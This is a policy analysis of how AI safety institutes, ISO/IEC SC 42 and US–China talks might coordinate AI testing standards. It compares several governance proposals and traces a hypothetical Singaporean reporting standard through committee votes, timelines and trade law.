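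Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have done some of the preparatory work through unofficial talks. Since October 2019, they have held 14 rounds on AI and international security and produced three reports on terminology. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua researchers, wants the two governments to support joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

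## Proposals for coordinating the tracks

The Network, SC 42 and the US–China dialogue overlap in subject, but nothing like the Vienna Agreement connects them. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort (2024) proposed making the AI safety institutes their hub. Fort suggested that three groups of countries could work in parallel and that the institutes' presence in all of them would keep the results consistent.

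### Three groups for different standards

In Fort's first group, the Seoul signatories would write standards for themselves through their institutes. The second group would add China, or could consist of just the American institute and a Chinese counterpart, since China might not want to join a forum made up mostly of America's partners. The third group is SC 42, where the institutes would advise their countries' national bodies.

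Fort scores each group on three criteria. Responsiveness is how quickly the group can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on whether the countries and interests concerned take part and accept the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write standards precise enough for someone to check compliance.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards | Fort's example |
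|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement and product testing | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces | Shared methods for interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) |

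These scores are Fort's judgements, and some are debatable. SC 42 gets a low score for expertise because its members are general standards bodies, but the experts they appoint often work for AI companies and know the subject well. Fort worries that industry could capture the process through them, which is a problem of independence more than knowledge. The Seoul group's high score for speed was a prediction, and the Network, its nearest equivalent, took 20 months to publish its first guidance.

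Interpretability also seems a poor example of work to assign to SC 42. Fort cites a NIST plan that lists it as needing more basic research, so it would be hard for a committee she considers slow and short of expertise.

Her reasons for matching standards to groups are more persuasive. A safety threshold depends on how much risk a country will accept, so governments with similar values should find it easier to agree on one. Terminology and interface standards become more useful as more countries adopt them. The United States and China may not share values, but each wants to know what the other would do after an accident. The incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 is close to the subject Fort had picked for them, though it isn't a standard.

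### Could the institutes keep the groups consistent?

Fort writes in her abstract that the institutes' central role "guarantees coherence among the different tracks", but in her conclusion she says only that it "could ensure coherence". The idea is that the same institutes would take part in every track and bring the same focus on safety to each.

The cautious version is easier to defend, because Fort doesn't explain how the institutes would settle a conflict. If the Seoul group wanted developers to report a serious incident within 24 hours, while the United States and China agreed on 72, the American institute would know about both deadlines but have no authority to change either. The Vienna Agreement, by contrast, specifies which committee drafts a shared standard and what ISO and CEN can do if one of them rejects it.

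The institutes also have much less influence in SC 42, where they have no seats, than in the Network, which they run. Fort acknowledges this and suggests that the institutes advise their national bodies and try to get their experts nominated to working groups.

AI safety institutes have no public role in the US–China track. Fort expected the American institute to negotiate with a Chinese counterpart such as CAICT, but it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent who announced the American proposal for an incident mechanism (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the September talks within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, where an institute that tests models has no obvious place.

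Fort's suggestion that the first group submit its standards to SC 42 is closer to a working mechanism. Passing a single text from the smaller group to the larger one would make rival versions less likely, and SC 42's adoption process allows it. But this would work better for test methods than for safety thresholds. Fort gives thresholds to the Seoul group because its members have similar values, and sending those thresholds to SC 42 would reopen the disagreements that the smaller group was meant to avoid.

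The best reply to these doubts is that experts who attend several groups can align the groups' texts without formal powers. In the Network's pilot exercise, three teams reconciled their maths scores by reading one another's code, without anyone having to order it. If one of the Singaporean testers later joined the working group on Singapore's SC 42 proposal for testing generative AI, they would know to ask for a rule on reporting the limit on answer length, which caused much of the trouble in the pilot.

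This approach works well when texts differ because one group doesn't know what another has learned. It works less well when governments disagree, for instance over how much a developer must disclose. It also depends on the same people attending both groups, and the institutes may have nobody at the US–China talks to introduce the Network's methods.

### What the other proposals rely on

Other people proposed at least six alternatives between February 2025 and July 2026. They differ mainly in what would do the coordinating.

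| Proposal | What does the coordinating | Could China take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes as the hub (Fort) | Shared people | Yes, in two of the three groups |
| US-led standards forum | A lead state | Unclear; OpenAI has spoken of democratic countries |
| US-led coalition | A lead state | Probably not |
| Enforceable G7 standards | A shared text, which national authorities enforce | Not as a G7 member |
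| "Network of networks" | Shared people, and ideas that spread between groups | Yes, in some of the networks |
| "Anchors and Hooks" | Shared texts | Yes, because there is nothing to join |
| UN coordination | A secretariat | Yes, as a UN member |

### A forum or coalition led by the United States

On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules.

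Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes a passage in which the forum would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". In the full article, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, countries would become members by following those rules. Their companies would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return get reliable access to advanced systems. Altman suggested starting with the G7 countries.

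Amodei's coalition focused more on security. The Next Web reports that he wanted cooperation on access to frontier models and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, as well as trade in chips that excluded China.

The main argument for American leadership is that the United States has many of the leading developers, so it can offer other governments access to the best models as a reason to join and keep to the rules. The Network has no such reward to offer. Altman also warned that without shared standards, each country would be left to impose its own restrictions.

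But other governments have reason to doubt that the access would last. Five days before the lunch, America imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreigners, even those living in America, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, restoring Fable 5 about three weeks later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for countries to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

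Carney nevertheless accepted at the lunch that the United States could lead a coalition, according to people who spoke to CNBC. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several of its members also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. So allies will work with a leader they don't fully trust, but they would be wise to get a written promise of access before building their rules around the forum's.

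The American government may not want to lead such a forum anyway. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke in February of the "rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). About two weeks before the G7 lunch, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). The administration might therefore accept a forum that compared cyberattack tests and left regulation to each government.

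Checking compliance would also be difficult. As SiliconANGLE points out, companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can't easily see into, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The audits Altman proposes could help, but they would need auditors with good access to the developers, and he doesn't say who would appoint them.

Neither version deals well with China. Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a case of rivals cooperating on a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union was a founding member, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane described Altman's forum as a place for "different democratic countries" to work together. Such a forum could align its members' standards with one another, but not with China's.

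Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, a rather different body that he chaired from 2011 to 2018. G20 leaders created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and China is a member. It coordinates the separate bodies that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets, although its decisions aren't legally binding. The board is much closer to a hub for several tracks than a coalition that leaves out China would be. The lunch ended without binding commitments to any of these designs.

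### Making the standards enforceable

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, responded to the companies in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He considers their offer self-serving, because common standards would give them a uniform market, but wants the G7 to accept it with two changes. Governments and civil society would help write the standards, and companies would have to comply with them. The standards would also cover business conduct, such as whether companies that control models and computing power let other developers use them.

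Wheeler's precedents come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It can blacklist a country that falls far short of them, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. (Wheeler credits G7 leaders with creating the committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bank governors founded it in 1974. The crisis led to the set of rules called Basel III.)

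Both examples support Wheeler's main point that a small group can write a text and leave national authorities to enforce it. Wheeler goes too far in calling a voluntary standard "only a suggestion", since customers can make one hard to ignore. But the description is more accurate for safety tests than for screw threads.

Banking regulators already had the power to inspect and punish banks, but most AI safety institutes have no such power over developers. The United States would probably have to pass a new law to grant it, which would conflict with its current policy. Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues. Wheeler's competition rules would add another disagreement about how much market power the companies should have. It would be easier to begin with a test that several governments already want.

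### A network of networks

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is too early to build a central coordinator. It favors a "network of networks", which it compares to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Similarly, if talks stall in one forum, governments can continue in another. Some groups will duplicate each other's work, but governments can learn from which ones succeed.

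Their main evidence is how AI principles spread from the G7, where Japan raised the subject in 2016. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed the work into a set of principles. Forty-four countries have taken these up, and the G20 used them for its own declaration. The G7 followed in 2023 with the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, and 49 governments outside the group supported it. Many of the same experts took part in several of these efforts, which did not need a central body to direct them.

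This is good evidence that ideas can spread between groups, but broad principles spread more easily than test methods, which have to be much more exact. Forty-four countries can agree that AI should be "trustworthy" and still interpret the word differently.

The internet comparison also supports some central coordination. Data can take any route only because all the networks follow the same protocols. And as Kerry and colleagues mention, ICANN manages the internet's names and numbers, without which two websites could end up with the same address. The internet is therefore mostly decentralised, with central coordination for the few things that have to be consistent everywhere. For AI tests, those might be the format of a report and the definitions of the settings it lists.

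More groups also mean more pairs of texts to compare. With *n* groups there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four groups make 6 pairs and eight make 28. Large governments may have enough staff to follow eight groups, but Kenya probably doesn't. Duplication is worthwhile while testers are still finding out which methods work, but it becomes harder to justify once they know.

### Anchors and Hooks

Governments could also coordinate by linking their documents, without joining a new group. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft that the non-profit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, offers a scheme for this. In this scheme, an "anchor" is a document that provides a foundation for others, and a "hook" builds on an anchor and connects it to another subject or to more detailed rules.

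The draft's example is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which companies can use to describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct. More detailed documents on managing risk can build on this framework. It can also link a company's voluntary reports to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, so that the company could reuse some of the same information for both.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion of the scheme among policy experts in April 2026. Some participants wanted guides matching a country's own rules to ISO/IEC 42001, the G7 code and NIST's risk management framework, so that a company could see which requirements it had already met. The mapping BSI describes between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act is one such guide.

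A major advantage of this approach is that rivals can use it without negotiating. China and the United States could each link their domestic rules to the same SC 42 standard, and a developer could use that standard to compare the two sets of rules. Neither government would have to change its rules first or accept the other's.

The experts also saw a danger of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that none of them organises the rest. They also worried that governments might harmonise their rules at the lowest level everyone could accept. An anchor can also lose political support. A revised Hiroshima reporting framework came out in May 2026, but the G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts at Évian a month later, according to Tanner and colleagues.

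Linking two documents doesn't settle a conflict between them. If one country requires ten attempts at a test and another requires one, a guide can only warn the developer about the difference. The TBT Agreement goes further and in effect gives some anchor standards legal force, but only for the products it covers and only when the standard comes from a body with open membership.

### The United Nations

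In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose that the UN use its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 member states, to connect the existing bodies without replacing ISO, IEC or ITU. They count 118 countries that take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, and argue that smaller clubs would write rules reflecting the interests of the few countries and companies that lead in AI.

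Under the plan, governments, supported by a small secretariat, would spend 24 months negotiating a roadmap with six annexes. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Another would set minimum requirements for what developers document and disclose, help governments work out which of their rules are equivalent, and provide templates for mutual recognition. Brazil and Kenya, for example, could use a UN template to accept each other's results on a test developed by SC 42. A further annex would compare three forms of permanent coordination: a council, a mechanism among UN agencies and an observatory.

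The Dialogue isn't set up to run the 24-month process that Camelli and de Mooij proposed in January 2026. The General Assembly designed it as a forum for exchanging views, not for negotiating, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more, in New York in May 2027. Even if the 24-month process had begun when the plan was published, it would finish about eight months after the New York session.

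Governments also did not take up a similar proposal in 2024, when a UN advisory body suggested a new UN body to coordinate AI standards. The Global Digital Compact they adopted that year only asked standards organisations to work together, as Kerry and colleagues note. Camelli and de Mooij expect resistance from supporters of existing initiatives, such as the G7's, and would present the UN's work as a complement to them. That might reassure the G7, but it wouldn't answer the American objection to international bodies that govern AI.

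Countries also have different priorities. Before the Geneva session, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building their countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. So a UN hub would probably spend much of its time on access to computing and training. That would give poorer countries a reason to take part, but it wouldn't settle how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

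In a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, one expert suggested a smaller role for the UN, as the "conductor of an orchestra" working through existing institutions. The UN could, for example, publish a yearly comparison of the tests that the Network, SC 42 and Chinese bodies use, and point out where they conflict, without needing a mandate to negotiate. Its new scientific panel, which has 40 members and a three-year term, might be well suited to this. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they didn't want to politicise the evidence, and comparing tests wouldn't require such recommendations. The bodies that wrote the tests would still have to decide which ones to change.

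## One testing practice followed through every track

*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to record the settings behind a score, including the temperature, the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before answering), the number of attempts and how the evaluator combines them. The method of combining attempts can change a result completely. A model that solves a puzzle in four attempts out of ten scores 40% if the evaluator averages the attempts, 100% if one success is enough, and zero if it has to succeed in most of them.

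Reporting these settings is a good candidate for a world standard because governments wouldn't have to agree on a level of risk or share secret test questions. Suppose Singapore tries to turn this advice into an International Standard that requires every test report to state the settings.

### Singapore makes a proposal

Singapore's AI safety institute can't propose a standard to SC 42, but Enterprise Singapore, the national body, can. Singapore is a participating member (P-member), according to IMDA's *Participation in international standardisation*, so Enterprise Singapore can also vote.

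The guidance lists what evaluators "should" record, but an auditor can't fail a laboratory for ignoring a recommendation, so the standard would first have to change "should" to "shall". Singapore would also need permission to reuse the Network's text. The ISO/IEC Directives say that contributors often give permission without a written agreement, but the Network has no published procedure for giving it. If one member objected, Singapore could still write its own clause on the same subject.

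Enterprise Singapore would then fill in a form, attach a draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. It would have to explain how the project fits the committee's business plan. Since October 2026, ISO has also required proposers to describe how they will consider the relevance of gender.

SC 42's leaders can review the proposal for up to two weeks before the P-members vote. A country that votes against must give a reason for its vote to count, but the secretariat isn't allowed to judge whether the reason is good. If the proposal wins the vote but too few countries offer experts, Singapore can ask for another four weeks to find them.

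The Network's members could probably supply the five countries' experts themselves. Eight of its nine countries are among the 25 P-members that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed for its May 2026 meeting. Kenya isn't, but a country can join SC 42 without belonging to the parent committee.

The proposal could fail at this point even if everyone likes the idea. Singapore already has a project on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, and other countries might reasonably ask why the new clause can't be added to that project.

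### Counting the votes

SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025. The numbers below assume that they all vote and that no abstentions or unexplained refusals reduce the count.

| Vote | Votes cast | Approvals needed | Most the Network's nine countries can supply | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 49 | 33 | 9 | 17 |
| Enquiry or final draft, P-members only | 49 | 37 | 9 | 13 |
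| Enquiry or final draft, with all O-members | 75 | 57, including 33 from P-members | 9 | 19 from any members, or 17 from P-members |

So Singapore would need at least 24 approvals from outside the Network to start the project, and 28 to get the draft through the enquiry vote if only P-members took part.

The EU could help, although it has no vote of its own in SC 42. If all 27 EU countries were P-members and voted with the Network's nine, they would have 35 votes, since France is in both groups. That would be enough for the proposal but two short of the 37 needed for the enquiry draft, so the other 14 P-members could block the draft even if one of them voted for it. These assumptions are also generous, because EU countries' national bodies make their own decisions and some may not be P-members.

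Abstentions make it easier to block a draft. If 14 P-members abstained and nobody outside the committee voted, only 35 votes would count, and nine votes against would be just over a quarter. The Network's nine countries, or any other nine members, could then block a draft by themselves.

The count would also change if SC 42 shared the project with SC 7, the JTC 1 committee on software and systems engineering. SC 42 discussed working with SC 7 on AI testing in 2021, and the two committees have a joint working group. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) describes an earlier rule under which only the lead committee's P-members counted towards the two-thirds majority. JSA has also published ISO's explanation of the 2026 change, which gives P-members of every committee involved an equal say, with one vote per country. If SC 7 brought in six more countries, the draft would need 42 approvals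 out of 55, and 14 refusals would block it.

### From proposal to publication

The Directives set no period for the working draft. The timetable below assumes 26 weeks, which seems reasonable for a short document based on an existing text. The quick version also assumes that SC 42 skips the committee draft, that the enquiry draft needs no technical changes, and that no time passes between stages. The slower version assumes one eight-week round of comments and that every office uses all the time it is allowed.

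| Step | Quick version | Slower version |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the proposal, vote and report of the result | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Working draft | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Committee draft, including revision | Skipped | 28 weeks |
| Enquiry vote | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Preparing and circulating the final draft | Skipped | 28 weeks |
| Final vote | Skipped | 6 weeks |
| Publication | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
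| Total | 52 weeks | 126 weeks |

If Singapore submitted its proposal at the start of January 2027, the standard would appear in January 2028 on the faster timetable and in June 2029 on the slower one. A second committee draft would add time.

A country that lost the argument could appeal within eight weeks of a decision. Suppose a P-member believed that SC 42's leaders had ignored its objection to reporting whether safeguards were switched off. It would appeal first to JTC 1, then to the technical management board, and finally to the council board, which has 12 weeks to decide. An appeal about a draft must involve a question of principle or a risk to ISO's or IEC's reputation. An appeal could delay publication, but the committee keeps working on the draft in the meantime, up to and including the final vote.

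### Europe votes on the same text

If SC 42 and Europe's JTC 21 agreed to develop the standard jointly under the Vienna Agreement, CEN and CENELEC could vote on it at the same time as ISO and IEC. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in 2021, and in October 2022 it set up a group to look for projects the two committees could develop together, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

A successful European vote would oblige 34 countries to adopt the standard, including Network members Britain and France. The parallel vote would add little time unless the standard also had to support an EU law. A failed legal check could then stop the vote for up to 12 weeks. Singapore could avoid that risk for now, because the Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models.

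If the European vote failed, the international standard could still go ahead. If the committees never agreed on a joint project, Europe could adopt the finished standard later, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001 after more than two years.

### A government uses the standard in a law

Publication wouldn't require any government to regulate AI. But if Brazil decided to require a security test for household robots that use AI, it would normally have to base its testing procedure on the relevant international guides under the TBT Agreement, probably including Singapore's standard. Brazil could still choose its own test and pass mark, since the standard would only cover what the laboratory reports.

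If Brazil had a good reason to depart from the standard, it would normally notify other WTO members and allow 60 days for comments. The Agreement might not apply to a model on a remote server.

ISO lists the WTO as a liaison organisation of SC 42, so the WTO can comment while the committee is still drafting. This doesn't mean the WTO has approved the finished standard. A panel wouldn't decide whether the standard counted unless a member brought a dispute, and the loser might be able to block the ruling by appealing.

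### Another country accepts the result

Suppose a Japanese laboratory tests the robot and the robot's maker sends the report to Brazil. The stated settings would let a Brazilian laboratory repeat part of the test, but under the TBT Agreement, Brazil could still refuse the Japanese result if it didn't think the procedure was good enough.

A repeat test could also give a different score for innocent reasons. The Network's guidance warns that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, and that a company running the model may weaken it by changing the configuration. The standard should therefore also require laboratories to report the margin of error and the date of the test.

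Existing recognition arrangements don't yet cover this kind of test. APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group of accreditation bodies, lists AI management systems among its fields. That could help one country accept another's certificate for a company's procedures, but not a score for the company's model. SC 42 supported a joint working group with ISO's conformity assessment committee for one project (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024), so the two committees could also work together on rules for laboratories that test models.

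The CB Scheme might accept the robot, but its members would first need a standard that sets a test and a pass mark, and Singapore's standard wouldn't do that. For a model on a server, the institutes would need to create their own arrangement. No rule sets a deadline for this step, so it could take longer than writing the standard.

### Will the standard be out of date?

Even the quick timetable is slow compared with changes in AI. A developer that released a new model every four months would bring out three in the 52 weeks and seven in the 126. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted about three weeks, less than the shortest SC 42 vote in Singapore's example.

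Test methods also change quickly. Of the 27 works in the bibliography of the Network's guidance, 24 date from 2025 or 2026 and none from before 2024. One of them, Singapore's framework for AI agents, had reached version 1.5 by May 2026.

SC 42 could help a reporting rule outlast these changes by requiring laboratories to report every setting they control that could affect the result, with current settings given as examples. This would be safer than a fixed list. The model in the Network's 2024 pilot, Llama 3.1 405B, had no reasoning-effort setting, so a list written then would now omit a setting that can strongly affect a score.

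SC 42 could also keep the examples up to date without rewriting the whole standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a committee can ask the technical management board to appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes, or it can publish the standard as a database. A laboratory that found a clause unclear could ask for a clarification. The responsible group should provide it within four weeks of accepting the request, but it can't add a requirement this way. A first edition can go up to five years before its review, but the committee can set an earlier date or start a revision at any time.

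To save time at the start, the Network could publish the reporting rule as a separate document, and Singapore could propose it for adoption. A proposal in January 2027 could lead to a standard that June, provided the text needed no immediate changes.

Singapore could instead add the rule to ISO/IEC 42119-8, its existing project. This is probably the best place to start, because the project already covers testing and doesn't need a new proposal vote. As a Technical Specification, the document would need only 33 approvals if all 49 P-members voted, but its status in a WTO dispute would be less certain. Once laboratories had used the rule and found its faults, SC 42 could convert the specification into an International Standard. A two-thirds vote would start the conversion, and the draft would then go through the wider enquiry vote.

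### A threshold for warning another government

The same route would work badly for the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Suppose, for example, that the rule for using the channel required each government to warn the other within two hours of learning that an AI agent from its own country had taken control of a power station in the other country. Neither government has proposed this rule.

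China's national body could ask SC 42 to make the practice an International Standard. The proposal would need support and experts from at least five countries, although only two would use the channel. Thirteen countries outside the channel could later block the draft. A threshold designed for two nuclear-armed rivals could also easily fail the Directives' requirement that an International Standard work in the world's main markets.

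Secrecy would be a bigger problem. ISO and IEC keep journalists out of committee meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on what others say there. But SC 42's drafts go to all its members and liaison organisations, and the enquiry draft goes to every national body. A precise threshold could reveal which attacks a government can detect and which ones it would leave unreported. A vague threshold could be published, but officials would then have to argue during an emergency about what it meant.

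Even a unanimous vote wouldn't oblige any government to warn another. ANSI, which votes for the United States in ISO, is a private organisation and can't commit the Treasury or the White House to warn China. The TBT Agreement wouldn't help either, because it covers rules for products and the threshold is a rule for governments. A laboratory also couldn't certify that a government would keep its promise.

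The two governments could settle the threshold faster by themselves. They could each decide privately which of 20 invented incidents would deserve a call, then compare answers. If they agreed on 16, they could discuss just the other four. They could also change the rule the day after a false alarm, without waiting for a ballot.

SC 42 could still help with the wording of the message. It has an early project on what to include in AI incident reports, and the two governments could borrow its terms so that both understood "loss of control" the same way. The governments would decide when to call and keep any secret details to themselves.

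### Who performs each function

In trade, different bodies admit members, choose the work, approve standards and handle disagreements. The institutes do some of this informally through the Network, but they have no equivalent for several functions that Singapore's standard would need.

| Function | Who performs it in trade | Do the institutes have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | ISO and IEC admit national members, which then choose their committees; WTO members negotiate terms with applicants | Partly: the Network has ten members but no published admission rule |
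| Agenda | National bodies and category A organisations, among others, propose ISO/IEC projects; P-members vote on them | Partly: members choose joint tests and subjects for guidance, and Britain coordinates |
| Decision | National bodies vote on International Standards | Partly: members agree on guidance but have no published voting rule |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC members must adopt European standards; WTO members must normally base technical regulations on relevant international standards | No: each member decides whether to use the guidance |
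| Recognition | Certification bodies in the CB Scheme accept one another's test results; accreditation bodies recognise one another's work | No: joint tests could build trust, but members have published no agreement to accept results |
| Disputes | ISO and IEC boards hear appeals about standards; IECEE's board hears disputes about certificates; WTO panels hear disputes about trade rules | No published procedure |
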